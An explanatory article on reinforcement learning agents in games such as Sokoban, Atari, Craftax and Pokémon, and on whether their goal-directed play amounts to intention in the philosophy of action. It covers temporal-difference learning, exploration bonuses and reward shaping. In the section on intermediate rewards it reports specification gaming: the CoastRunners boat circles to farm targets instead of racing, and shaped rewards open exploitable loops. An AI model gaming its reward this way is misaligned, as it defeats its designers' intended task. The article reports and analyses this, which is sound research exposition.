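# Game-playing reinforcement learning agents and whether their goal-directed behaviour is a form of intention

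## What a game-playing agent is and what intention means

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning rule then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs trained this way play chess, Go and many video games at least as well as skilled people. Much of their play looks purposeful because they make moves that gain nothing at the time but help them later. Whether such play involves intention is a question for the philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy that asks what separates what an agent does from what merely happens to it. The answer depends partly on how the programs work and partly on what "intention" means, which philosophers still dispute.

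In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse grid and pushes boxes onto target squares by walking into them. A box moves one square in the direction of the push, and nothing can pull it back. Suppose an agent stands between a box and its target. Pushing from there would move the box away from the target, perhaps into a corner, where it would be stuck and make the level impossible to finish. The agent instead walks several squares around the box and pushes it onto the target from the far side. A person watching would naturally say that the agent walked around the box in order to push it from the other side, which raises the question of whether the agent intended to do so.

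Detours like this are an ordinary part of the game. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a complete plan must include the path to the next box and the order in which to move the boxes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study a version with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off, and gains 10 for finishing the level, but it earns nothing for walking. So the explanation for the detour has to do with either the push that follows it or earlier games in which similar detours came before similar pushes.

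### The loop of observation, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. The term is technical and doesn't imply that the system has intentions or acts for reasons. However, Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their surroundings may even act for reasons.

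At each step the Sokoban agent receives the state of the board, moves up, down, left or right, and then receives a reward and the new state of the board. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, after which the game resets. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts this with the training of AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures. AlexNet receives the correct label for every picture, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Nobody tells the Sokoban agent which move was correct, and every move changes the board it faces next. This allows what Butlin calls instrumental behaviour, in which the system produces an action because the action contributes to success over the episode, for instance by making a later reward reachable.

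The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers. Engineers often stop adjusting them once the agent plays well enough.

The reward is the number that drives this learning. Engineers choose it to express what they want done, and it shapes the policy during training, but it is not necessarily the goal that the finished agent pursues. An agent whose policy is frozen will usually play exactly as before if it stops receiving rewards.

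Value is the total future reward expected from a situation, or from an action taken in it. In a toy game, an agent can either take a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or take a key, open a door with it, and take a treasure worth 10. Taking the key and opening the door earn no reward, but taking the key has a high value because it leads to the treasure.

How high depends on discounting. Most methods multiply a reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that the quantity to maximise is

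R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0.9, the treasure is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 at the start of the game, far more than the coin. With γ at 0.3 it is worth only 0.9, and the best policy takes the coin. The prizes are the same in both cases. An engineer's setting decides whether patience pays.

Agents also differ in whether they use a model of the game, which predicts the results of actions. DeepMind's MuZero is model-based because it learns such a model and uses it to search through possible continuations before it moves. This is a form of planning, which means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted results. A model-free agent learns without being given a model or having one trained separately. DQN, which reached human-level play on Atari games in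 2015 with the game score as its reward, is model-free, and so is the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues. The term describes how an agent is trained, not what its network ends up containing, so a model-free agent could still learn to plan, as Bush and colleagues argue theirs does.

Researchers favour games because the rules never change, the score measures success, and a computer can easily play enormous numbers of rounds. Ashton and Franklin (2025) point out in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that model-free methods succeed only where experience is easy to gather. The Sokoban agent learned from 250 million steps of play. In Sokoban, a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves before the trouble shows, so a player that looks only at the next reward will do badly. Games also suit questions about purpose because an experimenter can set up the same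 position twice, change one thing, and see whether the move changes, which isn't possible with a person's everyday life.

### Three senses of intention

Intention is easy to confuse with intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. A belief that the box is in the corner is about the box, and a street map is about a town. Intentions are also about something, but most things with intentionality are not intentions. For example, a pattern of activity inside a network might represent the position of a box without involving any intention. Some writers use the word differently. Ashton and Franklin use "intentionality" in their title to mean acting with intent.

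*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), the book that set the terms of the modern debate, begins with three uses of the word "intention". A person can do something intentionally, as opposed to by accident or by reflex. A person can act with a further intention, as when someone types in order to write an introduction. And a person can have an intention for the future, such as finishing an article by the end of the month. In the Sokoban scene, these uses raise three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others. Does the agent push the box intentionally? Does it walk round the box with the intention of pushing it? And did it already intend, at the start of the level, to deal with this box after the others?

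Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into a house, and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water contains poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) interprets him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends their deaths. Anscombe herself held that the poisoning is not intentional if he can truly say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job.

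In a second case, from Bratman (1984), *Two Faces of Intention*, a player who is equally good with both hands plays two video games at once, steering a missile towards a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, since it improves his chance of hitting one. Suppose that he hits the first, through skill and in just the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally, but Bratman denies that he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard for the second target, so he would have had to intend to hit that as well, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen. Some philosophers resist this conclusion by arguing that the demand for consistency can be overridden in a case like this. If Bratman is right, though, hitting a target intentionally does not show that the player intended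 to hit it.

Intentions for the future raise a separate difficulty, because a person can have them before doing anything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson first treated talk of "the intention with which" someone acts as a way of redescribing the action in terms of its reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that this leaves out the person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book, because there is no action to redescribe.

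Work on artificial agents has mostly concerned the intention with which an agent acts, meaning its purpose in making a move. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in this sense and distinguishes it from intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states. This sense also fits the detour most directly, because the watcher's "in order to" is a claim about purpose.

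### What the accounts ask for

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to act with an intention. Belief–desire accounts, which draw on Anscombe's link between intention and reasons and on a 1963 paper by Davidson, hold that a person acts with an intention when a desire for some result and a belief that the act serves it together explain the act. Planning accounts, above all Bratman's, treat intentions as states distinct from beliefs and desires, typically parts of plans that settle in advance what to do. Interpretive accounts, above all Daniel Dennett's, hold that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict what it does.

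Philosophers grouped in the belief–desire family disagree about what intention is. Davidson held that reasons are causes, and *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) presents this claim as a distinct step in his argument. Anscombe denied that an intention causes the action in that way, and she did not reduce intention to belief and desire. Computer scientists have no agreed definition either. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition as an open problem and recalls that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multiagent systems.

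Because no definition of intention is accepted by everyone, it is more useful to ask which features an agent has. Four features are central to these disputes, and accounts of intention differ in which of them they require.

The first feature is selection by results, meaning that training kept the move because moves like it led to the outcome. In earlier games, the agent made detours before pushes that scored, and learning made detours more likely. Butlin holds that a system can have goals only if it has the right kind of history of learning or selection. This feature lies in the agent's past, so present behaviour cannot establish it. Butlin therefore accepts that a program which learned by imitation to copy a reinforcement learner move for move would not be an agent.

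Next, the behaviour may change if the outcome is already secure. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants but would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, which shows that she waters them to make them grow. Under their first, informal definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to bring about the outcome. This test separates purposes from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still set it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. In Sokoban, the test is whether the agent would still make the detour if the box were going to reach the target without it. An agent that merely had a habit of circling boxes would still make the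 detour, even if the habit had worked well in training.

There is also representation, where something inside the agent stands for a future outcome and guides the present move. The representation must affect the move, so that altering it changes what the agent does. Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard for planning, which requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Researchers can look for such states directly in a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports finding future moves stored in a network that plays Sokoban.

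The fourth feature is a plan that persists and constrains later choices. Bratman calls people "planning creatures", who decide matters ahead of time and let those decisions guide what they do later. A human player who has decided that the left-hand box goes on the top target stops considering that target for the other boxes. Such a plan can be hard to detect, because an agent that recomputes its choice at every step will keep reaching the same answer while the board changes little, and will look just as committed. Its behaviour will differ from that of an agent with a lasting plan only when something happens that might lead an agent to switch.

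A causal belief–desire account relies most on a representation that guides the agent's behaviour, because it requires a desire and a belief to produce the act. Bratman's account adds a plan that persists over time. An interpretive account needs no direct evidence of either the representation or the plan, provided the behaviour is regular enough to predict. People who hold different accounts can therefore disagree about whether the same detour is intentional while agreeing on how the agent works.

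Some philosophers also require awareness. For Anscombe, intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and a person who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this knowledge need not be a conscious belief. Ashton and Franklin, following the philosopher Markus Schlosser, require less than awareness. They hold that a habitual action can be intentional if the person could bring the intention behind it to consciousness. A Sokoban network produces a move and an estimate of value, and it cannot answer questions about either. But Anscombe was willing to speak of intention in animals, which cannot answer questions about their actions either.

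## How a delayed reward comes to select earlier moves

In the key-and-treasure game, the route through the door earns nothing until the agent takes the treasure, yet a well-trained agent starts by taking the key. Training must have passed credit for the treasure back to the moves that made it reachable. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the problem can be severe in video games, where feedback about an action may arrive thousands of steps later.

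### One step back per game

The most common method is temporal-difference learning. Its best-known form, Q-learning, dates from 1989, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's early breakthroughs. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table of its current estimates, Q(s, a), of the value of each action a it can take in each situation s.

After each move the agent has two pieces of information that it lacked before: the reward R and the new situation s′. It can now make a better-informed estimate of what the move was worth, by adding the reward to the discounted value of a′, the best action available in the new situation. The gap between the new estimate and the old one is the temporal-difference error:

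R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A positive error means that the move turned out better than the old estimate. The agent then shifts the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α (alpha) is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. If the move ends the game, no further reward can follow, so Q(s′, a′) counts as zero. The agent is never given the true value of its move, so it corrects one estimate with another that includes one more step of real play.

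Suppose the agent plays the key-and-treasure game with a step size of 0.5, γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0, and happens to reach the treasure in its first game. Taking the key brings no reward and leads to a door whose estimate is 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for the key doesn't change. The same happens when the agent opens the door. Taking the treasure brings a reward of 10 and ends the game, so the error is 10 and the estimate for the treasure rises by half of that, to 5.

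In the second game, taking the key still leads to a door with an estimate of 0, so the key's estimate stays at 0. But opening the door now leads to a treasure with an estimate of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of it raises the door's estimate to 2.25. In the third game, taking the key leads for the first time to a door with a positive estimate. The error is 0.9 × 2.25 − 0, or about 2.03, and half of it raises the key's estimate to 1.01.

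| Successful games so far | Take the key | Open the door | Take the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The coin is worth 1, and its estimate rises towards 1 without passing it. The key therefore overtakes the coin after the third successful game, however often the agent has taken the coin in between. Before that, an agent that has tried the coin even once will rate it above the key, so it will reach the treasure three times only if training makes it try moves it rates lower. The key's value settles at 10γ², which exceeds the coin's only if γ is above about 0.32.

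Value moves back one step per game in this version. If the treasure were a hundred moves away, the estimate for the first move would still be zero after ninety-nine successful games.

The rule also gives useful moves more value than needless ones that happen to come before a success. Suppose the agent could stand still for a turn at the start. Some successful games would include a pause, and the pause would gain value because the treasure is still reachable after it. But its value would settle at 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, below the 8.1 for taking the key at once, so the agent would learn not to pause.

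Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of the best possible play, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the step size meets certain conditions. This holds even while the agent itself plays imperfectly, because each update assumes that the best action comes next. In one of their examples, an agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off, and it moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the cliff's edge, and the agent sometimes falls. A related method called Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones, and it settles on a longer path away from the edge. The rewards are identical, so the difference in the learning rule alone changes which route training selects.

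### Replacing the table with a network

A table of values works for a game with three situations. For an Atari game, it would need a separate entry for every sequence of screens, and nothing the agent learned from one entry would carry over to another, even if the screens differed by a single pixel. A neural network can avoid this problem by estimating values for screens it has never received. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that before 2013 most people in the field thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games.

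The network in DQN takes in four recent screens, reduced to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, and outputs an estimated value for each available joystick action. Learning uses the same error as before, but adjusts the network's parameters rather than a table entry, so that the estimate moves towards R + γQ(s′, a′). All screens share these parameters, so learning from one screen also affects the estimates for similar ones.

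Sharing also makes learning unstable. An adjustment that raises the estimate for one screen often raises the estimates for the next screen too, and those are part of the first estimate's target. The target then moves away as the estimate approaches it. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by computing the targets with an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally.

Their other main device was experience replay, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) had already used in an earlier version of the system. The agent stores its recent moves with their results, a million frames' worth in the 2015 version, and learns from random samples of them. This helps with delayed rewards. In the key-and-treasure game, replaying the three moves of the first successful game in reverse order would bring the treasure to 5, the door to 2.25 and the key to 1.01 in a single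 pass. Random sampling is less efficient, but it can still pass value back to earlier moves without another visit to the treasure. Kumaran and Hassabis report in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 49 games, for about 38 days of playing time per game. Their method, DQN, beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, which let the ball bounce around behind it and destroy many bricks. Its estimate of future reward was about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 when it was about to break through, and passed 23 once the ball was behind the wall.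 Value passed back from earlier games would produce the rise before the breakthrough, even though it looks like anticipation. In those games, many points had come soon after similar screens.

This process had a limited range. DQN used a γ of 0.99 and chose an action about fifteen times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one. DQN still did poorly at games that needed longer strategies, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

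The learned behaviour closely follows the reward used in training, even when that differs from the game's score. Because scores vary widely between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues capped each reward at 1 during training, and they acknowledged that this left the agent unable to tell large rewards from small ones. In the key-and-treasure game, such a cap would make the treasure and the coin worth 1 each. With γ at 0.99, taking the key would be worth 0.98, so the agent would learn to take the coin, although the treasure would still add more to the game's score.

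The depth of the network mattered less than the publicity suggested. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) identified the assumptions about images built into DQN's network, wrote simple features based on them, and reached competitive scores with a linear method. Far-sighted play like DQN's therefore does not by itself require elaborate processing inside the agent.

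### Adjusting the policy directly

An agent can also learn from delayed rewards through Monte Carlo control. It plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages the results, without passing estimates from one step to the next. After one successful game, it has already recorded 8.1 for taking the key.

A drawback of the Monte Carlo method is that it ignores what the agent has learned about the situations along the way. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an observer watches eight short episodes. Seven start in situation B, and six of those end with a reward of 1 while the other ends with 0. The eighth starts in situation A, moves to B, and ends with 0. The Monte Carlo method estimates the value of A as 0, because the only episode that included A ended with no reward. Temporal-difference learning estimates it as ¾, because A led to B, and six of the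 eight episodes that passed through B ended with a reward of 1. The second estimate is the better prediction if what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there.

Policy-gradient methods go a step further and need not estimate the value of actions at all. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and after a game the learning rule makes the moves that the agent played more or less probable, depending on how well the game went:

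θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and G is the discounted reward that followed. Changing the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes the action more probable. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average result, so moves from better-than-average games become more probable and moves from worse-than-average games become less probable.

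Suppose a new agent takes the key half the time and the coin half the time. Games with the key bring 8.1 and games with the coin bring 1, so the average is 4.55. A game with the key comes out 3.55 above average, so the update makes the agent more likely to take the key. The update after a game with the coin has the same effect, because that game comes out 3.55 below average and the agent becomes less likely to take the coin.

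In any single game, useless moves get credit along with useful ones. Useless moves appear in bad games as often as in good ones, so their credit cancels out, but only over many games. Actor–critic methods reduce this noise by training a value estimate alongside the policy and using the temporal-difference error in place of G − b. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues learned this way, so its network outputs a value estimate with each move.

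### From selected moves to goals

All these methods produce an agent that makes certain moves because of what similar moves led to before. Butlin argues in the 2022 article that a system gets its goals from such a history. The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Dretske set three conditions for this. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of that correlation.

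For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets produce. That state now triggers pecking because it occurred when red pellets were present. Dretske concludes that the state represents the pellets and that the pecking is an action.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Like a heart, it performs a function without being an agent.

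Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning qualifies because the term Q(s′, a′) brings the value of the next situation into the update. AlexNet's learning rule has no such term, so even if the network's answers affected which picture came next, the rule would not take that effect into account.

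Butlin does not count a robot as an agent if its programmer wrote out the route through one particular maze, because the robot did not learn its moves, even though they serve a later result. Butlin also generally excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices never change the situation it faces. An agent that uses Monte Carlo control qualifies, although it keeps no record of where its actions lead. Where an action leads affects the total reward, which in turn affects the learning, and Butlin thinks that is enough. Instrumental behaviour in this sense therefore does not require the agent to represent the outcome, either during training or afterwards.

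The step from instrumental behaviour to goals borrows from biology, where a mainstream view holds that a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever natural selection preserved it for. Lasting because of its effects is not enough to give something a function. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes poison everyone who comes to mend it, the leak lasts because it poisons people, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in tying functions to particular processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Training like AlexNet's gives functions to features of the network. With reward learning, one can also explain what the whole system does by how outputs of that kind contribute to later reward, and for Butlin this kind of explanation attributes a goal to the system. Biologists' talk of goals is itself contested. Okasha (2022),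 in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether it reports objective facts, expresses an anthropomorphic bias or serves as a useful heuristic.

### Acting for a result or being shaped by it

Even if Butlin is right that the agent's history gives it a goal, this doesn't show that the agent takes the key in order to get the treasure. The history supports part of that further claim. If the treasure had been somewhere else during training, the agent would have learned a different first move, so the treasure explains why the agent tends to take the key.

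But at the start of the game, a finished agent with a table compares 8.1 for the key with 1 for the coin and takes the larger. The 8.1 is an amount of expected reward and does not record where the reward will come from. If the key led straight to a treasure worth 9, with no door in between, the entry would also be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent would make the same comparison. The table also does not separate means from ends. It contains 8.1 for the key, 9 for the door and 10 for the treasure, and nothing marks the treasure as the one the game rewards. Only the learning rule treated the reward separately, and that rule no longer operates once training is over.

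A network could contain more than a table does. Mnih and colleagues examined the last internal layer of DQN while it played Space Invaders and found that some screens that looked different produced similar activity when the expected reward was similar. We would expect this if the layer mainly encodes amounts of reward, but other parts of a network, or other networks, could still represent particular outcomes.

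Butlin considers the objection that an account of action should be based on what happens in the agent when it acts, such as reasoning, and replies that it is hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet this way. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a good reply about what makes something an agent, but it is weaker when applied to intention, because anyone who thinks intention requires a present state of mind can accept that both systems lack that state and differ only in their pasts.

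Relying on history also has a drawback. Philosophers imagine a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, and Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first. Similarly, an engineer could work out the four values in the key-and-treasure game by hand and type them into an empty table. The resulting agent would play exactly as the trained one does, by comparing the same numbers, but on the historical view only the trained one would have a goal. A defender of this view can answer that people already accept this about functions. A stone that happens to be shaped like an axe head, for example, is not for chopping. That answer works for functions, but it seems less natural for an agent's purpose in making a move, which people ordinarily take to be a fact about the agent when it moves.

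Butlin's 2022 article states that its account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later work also distinguishes goals from desires. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents have goals that are only implicit in their reward signals, and even a system that represents its goals may not desire anything. The slides illustrate this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on radios but sees no value in having them on. If desire requires more than such a state, a history of reward will not satisfy a belief–desire account of intention.

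Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, focuses instead on how a system currently processes representations, and holds that different kinds of sophistication in this processing produce different degrees or varieties of goal-directedness. An agent that only looks up values would presumably rank low on such a scale. If someone emptied the treasure chest, the agent would still go for the key until further training lowered the value stored for that move.

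## How agents learn long sequences when reward is rare

A learning rule can credit earlier moves for a reward only after the agent has reached that reward, and in a long game that may never happen. Suppose an agent has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of 20 moves earns a reward. An agent that moves at random will need an average of 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) attempts to find that sequence. At a million attempts per second, this would take about 13 days. A sequence of 40 moves would take about 38 billion years at the same rate.

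The agent learns nothing from the failed attempts, because the temporal-difference error stays at zero until the first success. A small reward nearby can make the problem worse. If the key in the key-and-treasure game were 20 moves away and the coin were beside the start, the agent would soon learn to take the coin, which ends the game, and would then explore even less.

Dividing the search makes it much shorter. If the agent could tell that it had the first ten moves right, and could return to that point at will, each half would take about a million attempts. Most methods for dealing with rare reward work roughly like this, but they differ in how the agent recognises progress.

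### Novelty and saved positions

The standard example of rare reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer searches a temple. To earn any points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, get past a rolling skull and reach a key, and a bad fall means losing a life. The DQN agent of Mnih and colleagues scored 0, the same as random play, while their professional tester scored 4,367.

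One remedy is to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest form, the agent counts its visits N(s) to each situation s, and learns from the reward

R + β/√N(s)

where β (beta) sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Value then passes back from a new room to the moves that led there, just as it would from a treasure. As the room becomes familiar its bonus fades, and the agent does better by going further.

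Counting visits to each screen doesn't work well when screens rarely repeat exactly. Random network distillation (RND), which OpenAI introduced in 2018, uses a prediction error instead. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so the error can serve as the bonus for novelty. RND averaged about 8,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally completed the first level.

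An agent can learn complex behaviour from such bonuses alone. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent received no task reward in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. It still unlocked more of the game's achievements than agents that used RND or two other exploration bonuses. Training selected for making tools only because tools lead to more new experience, though a spectator might well say that the agent gathers materials in order to make tools.

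Novelty isn't always useful, however. Peter Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, at first rewarded it for unfamiliar screens. The agent lingered in an area with moving water and wandering characters, where the picture kept changing although nothing was happening.

Bonuses also fade before the agent has finished exploring a place. While using up the bonus in one corridor, it may forget how to get back to another. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, avoids this by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached, each with a saved game. It picks a promising place, loads the saved game, makes random moves and adds any new places to the archive. If it finds a better route to a place already in the archive, it replaces the old one. Once it has a high-scoring route, a second stage trains a neural network to follow it reliably despite small random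 disturbances.

Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and over 650,000 when the researchers supplied extra information about the game, such as the player character's position. These scores required very long sequences of correct moves, yet the algorithm's first stage found those sequences by making random moves and recording the states it reached. It used no policy to choose moves and did not predict where they would lead.

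### Rewards along the way

Engineers can also reward steps towards the final result. This makes learning much faster, but it changes what the agent learns to do, sometimes in ways the engineers did not expect.

Suppose an engineer adds a reward of 2 for taking the key in the key-and-treasure game. With γ at 0.9, the route to the treasure is now worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. But if the agent can drop the key and take it again, repeating this forever is worth 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + …, or about 10.5, so the best policy never opens the door.

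Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that some bonuses avoid this problem. The engineer gives each situation a score Φ (phi), with 0 for the end of the game, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Such a bonus never changes which policy is best. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Taking the key then adds 1.8 to the agent's reward, and dropping it subtracts 2. The discounted total for taking and dropping the key is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

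OpenAI encountered a loop of this kind in 2016, when it trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress around it. The researchers had assumed that an agent seeking a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

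This agent never earned a reward for finishing the race, so nothing in its training made the targets a means to finishing. Its circling was well-timed instrumental behaviour directed at hitting the targets, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward. People often describe the agent as pursuing a means as if it were the end, which is how it looked to the researchers, who took the targets to represent progress in the race. An observer can therefore understand the purpose of a game and still misjudge what an agent is trying to achieve in it.

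Engineers have used well-chosen intermediate rewards to train agents on Pokémon Red, a game that takes a person more than twenty hours and gives almost no score along the way. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained an agent that played as far as Cerulean City, early in the game. They also found that agents exploited some of the intermediate rewards. In February 2025 an overlapping team, led by David Rubinstein, reported finishing the game with a network of fewer than 10 million parameters. They rewarded it for things such as reaching story events and exploring new ground. Much of the direction in the agents' play therefore came from people who already knew the route through the game.

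### Practising in an imagined game

Another approach reduces how much real play an agent needs. Dreamer, a model-based agent developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy on sequences that its learned model generates, including the rewards, so one stretch of real play can be the basis for many imagined ones. When Dreamer plays, the policy picks each move directly, without first searching through possible futures.

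Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. A player must make a series of tools before collecting a diamond. According to Scientific American, earlier systems had relied on videos of human play or on researchers leading them through the steps. Dreamer explored by itself, but it had the help of a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond. A learned model can't solve the problem of rare reward on its own, because it can predict only the kinds of reward the agent has already encountered.

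A later version, Dreamer 4, learned to get diamonds without playing the real game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training agents inside of scalable world models* describes how the agent learned from recordings and practised inside its model. The people who made the recordings had already done the exploring.

Training partly on imagined play can greatly reduce the real play an agent needs. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained on both real and imagined play in Craftax-Classic. After a million real steps, it earned 69.66% of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players.

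### From 18% to 71% in Craftax

Craftax-Classic is a fast copy of an earlier research game inspired by Minecraft. *Craftax* (2024) reports that a simple agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reached about 90% of the maximum return in 51 minutes. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can move in each update.

Despite that figure, the last steps of the longest chains remain difficult. The game has 22 achievements, so an agent can reach 90% while almost always missing two of them. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent after 10 billion steps of training. The agent completed almost every achievement in each episode but struggled with the two that come last in their chains, eating a plant it had grown and collecting a diamond. It collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes.

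The full version of Craftax is much harder. It has 67 achievements and nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* reported that the best agent still averaged 18% of the maximum reward. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that earned 71%. It makes armour, casts fireballs and fights its way down to the sixth level of the dungeon. It learned from scratch over 20 billion steps, with no human play to copy.

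Cornelisse first measured how far random play would get in Craftax. In 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each, an untrained network placed a stone in about one episode in a hundred and entered the dungeon in about four in a thousand. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. But Craftax rewards intermediate steps. The agent gets a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and some achievements make others possible. Once it has learned to collect wood reliably, for instance, it can stumble on achievements that require wood. Because each achievement is rewarded only once per episode, the agent can't keep collecting the same rewards by going in circles, as the boat did.

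The cause of the jump from 18% to 71% is less clear. Cornelisse's agent used PPO, which was already a standard method, and a 14-million-parameter network with a form of memory. The most obvious difference is that it trained for 20 billion steps, whereas comparisons on Craftax commonly allow 1 billion, as *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) does. Better novelty bonuses are probably not essential, since a method without any was competitive with RND in that paper's comparison.

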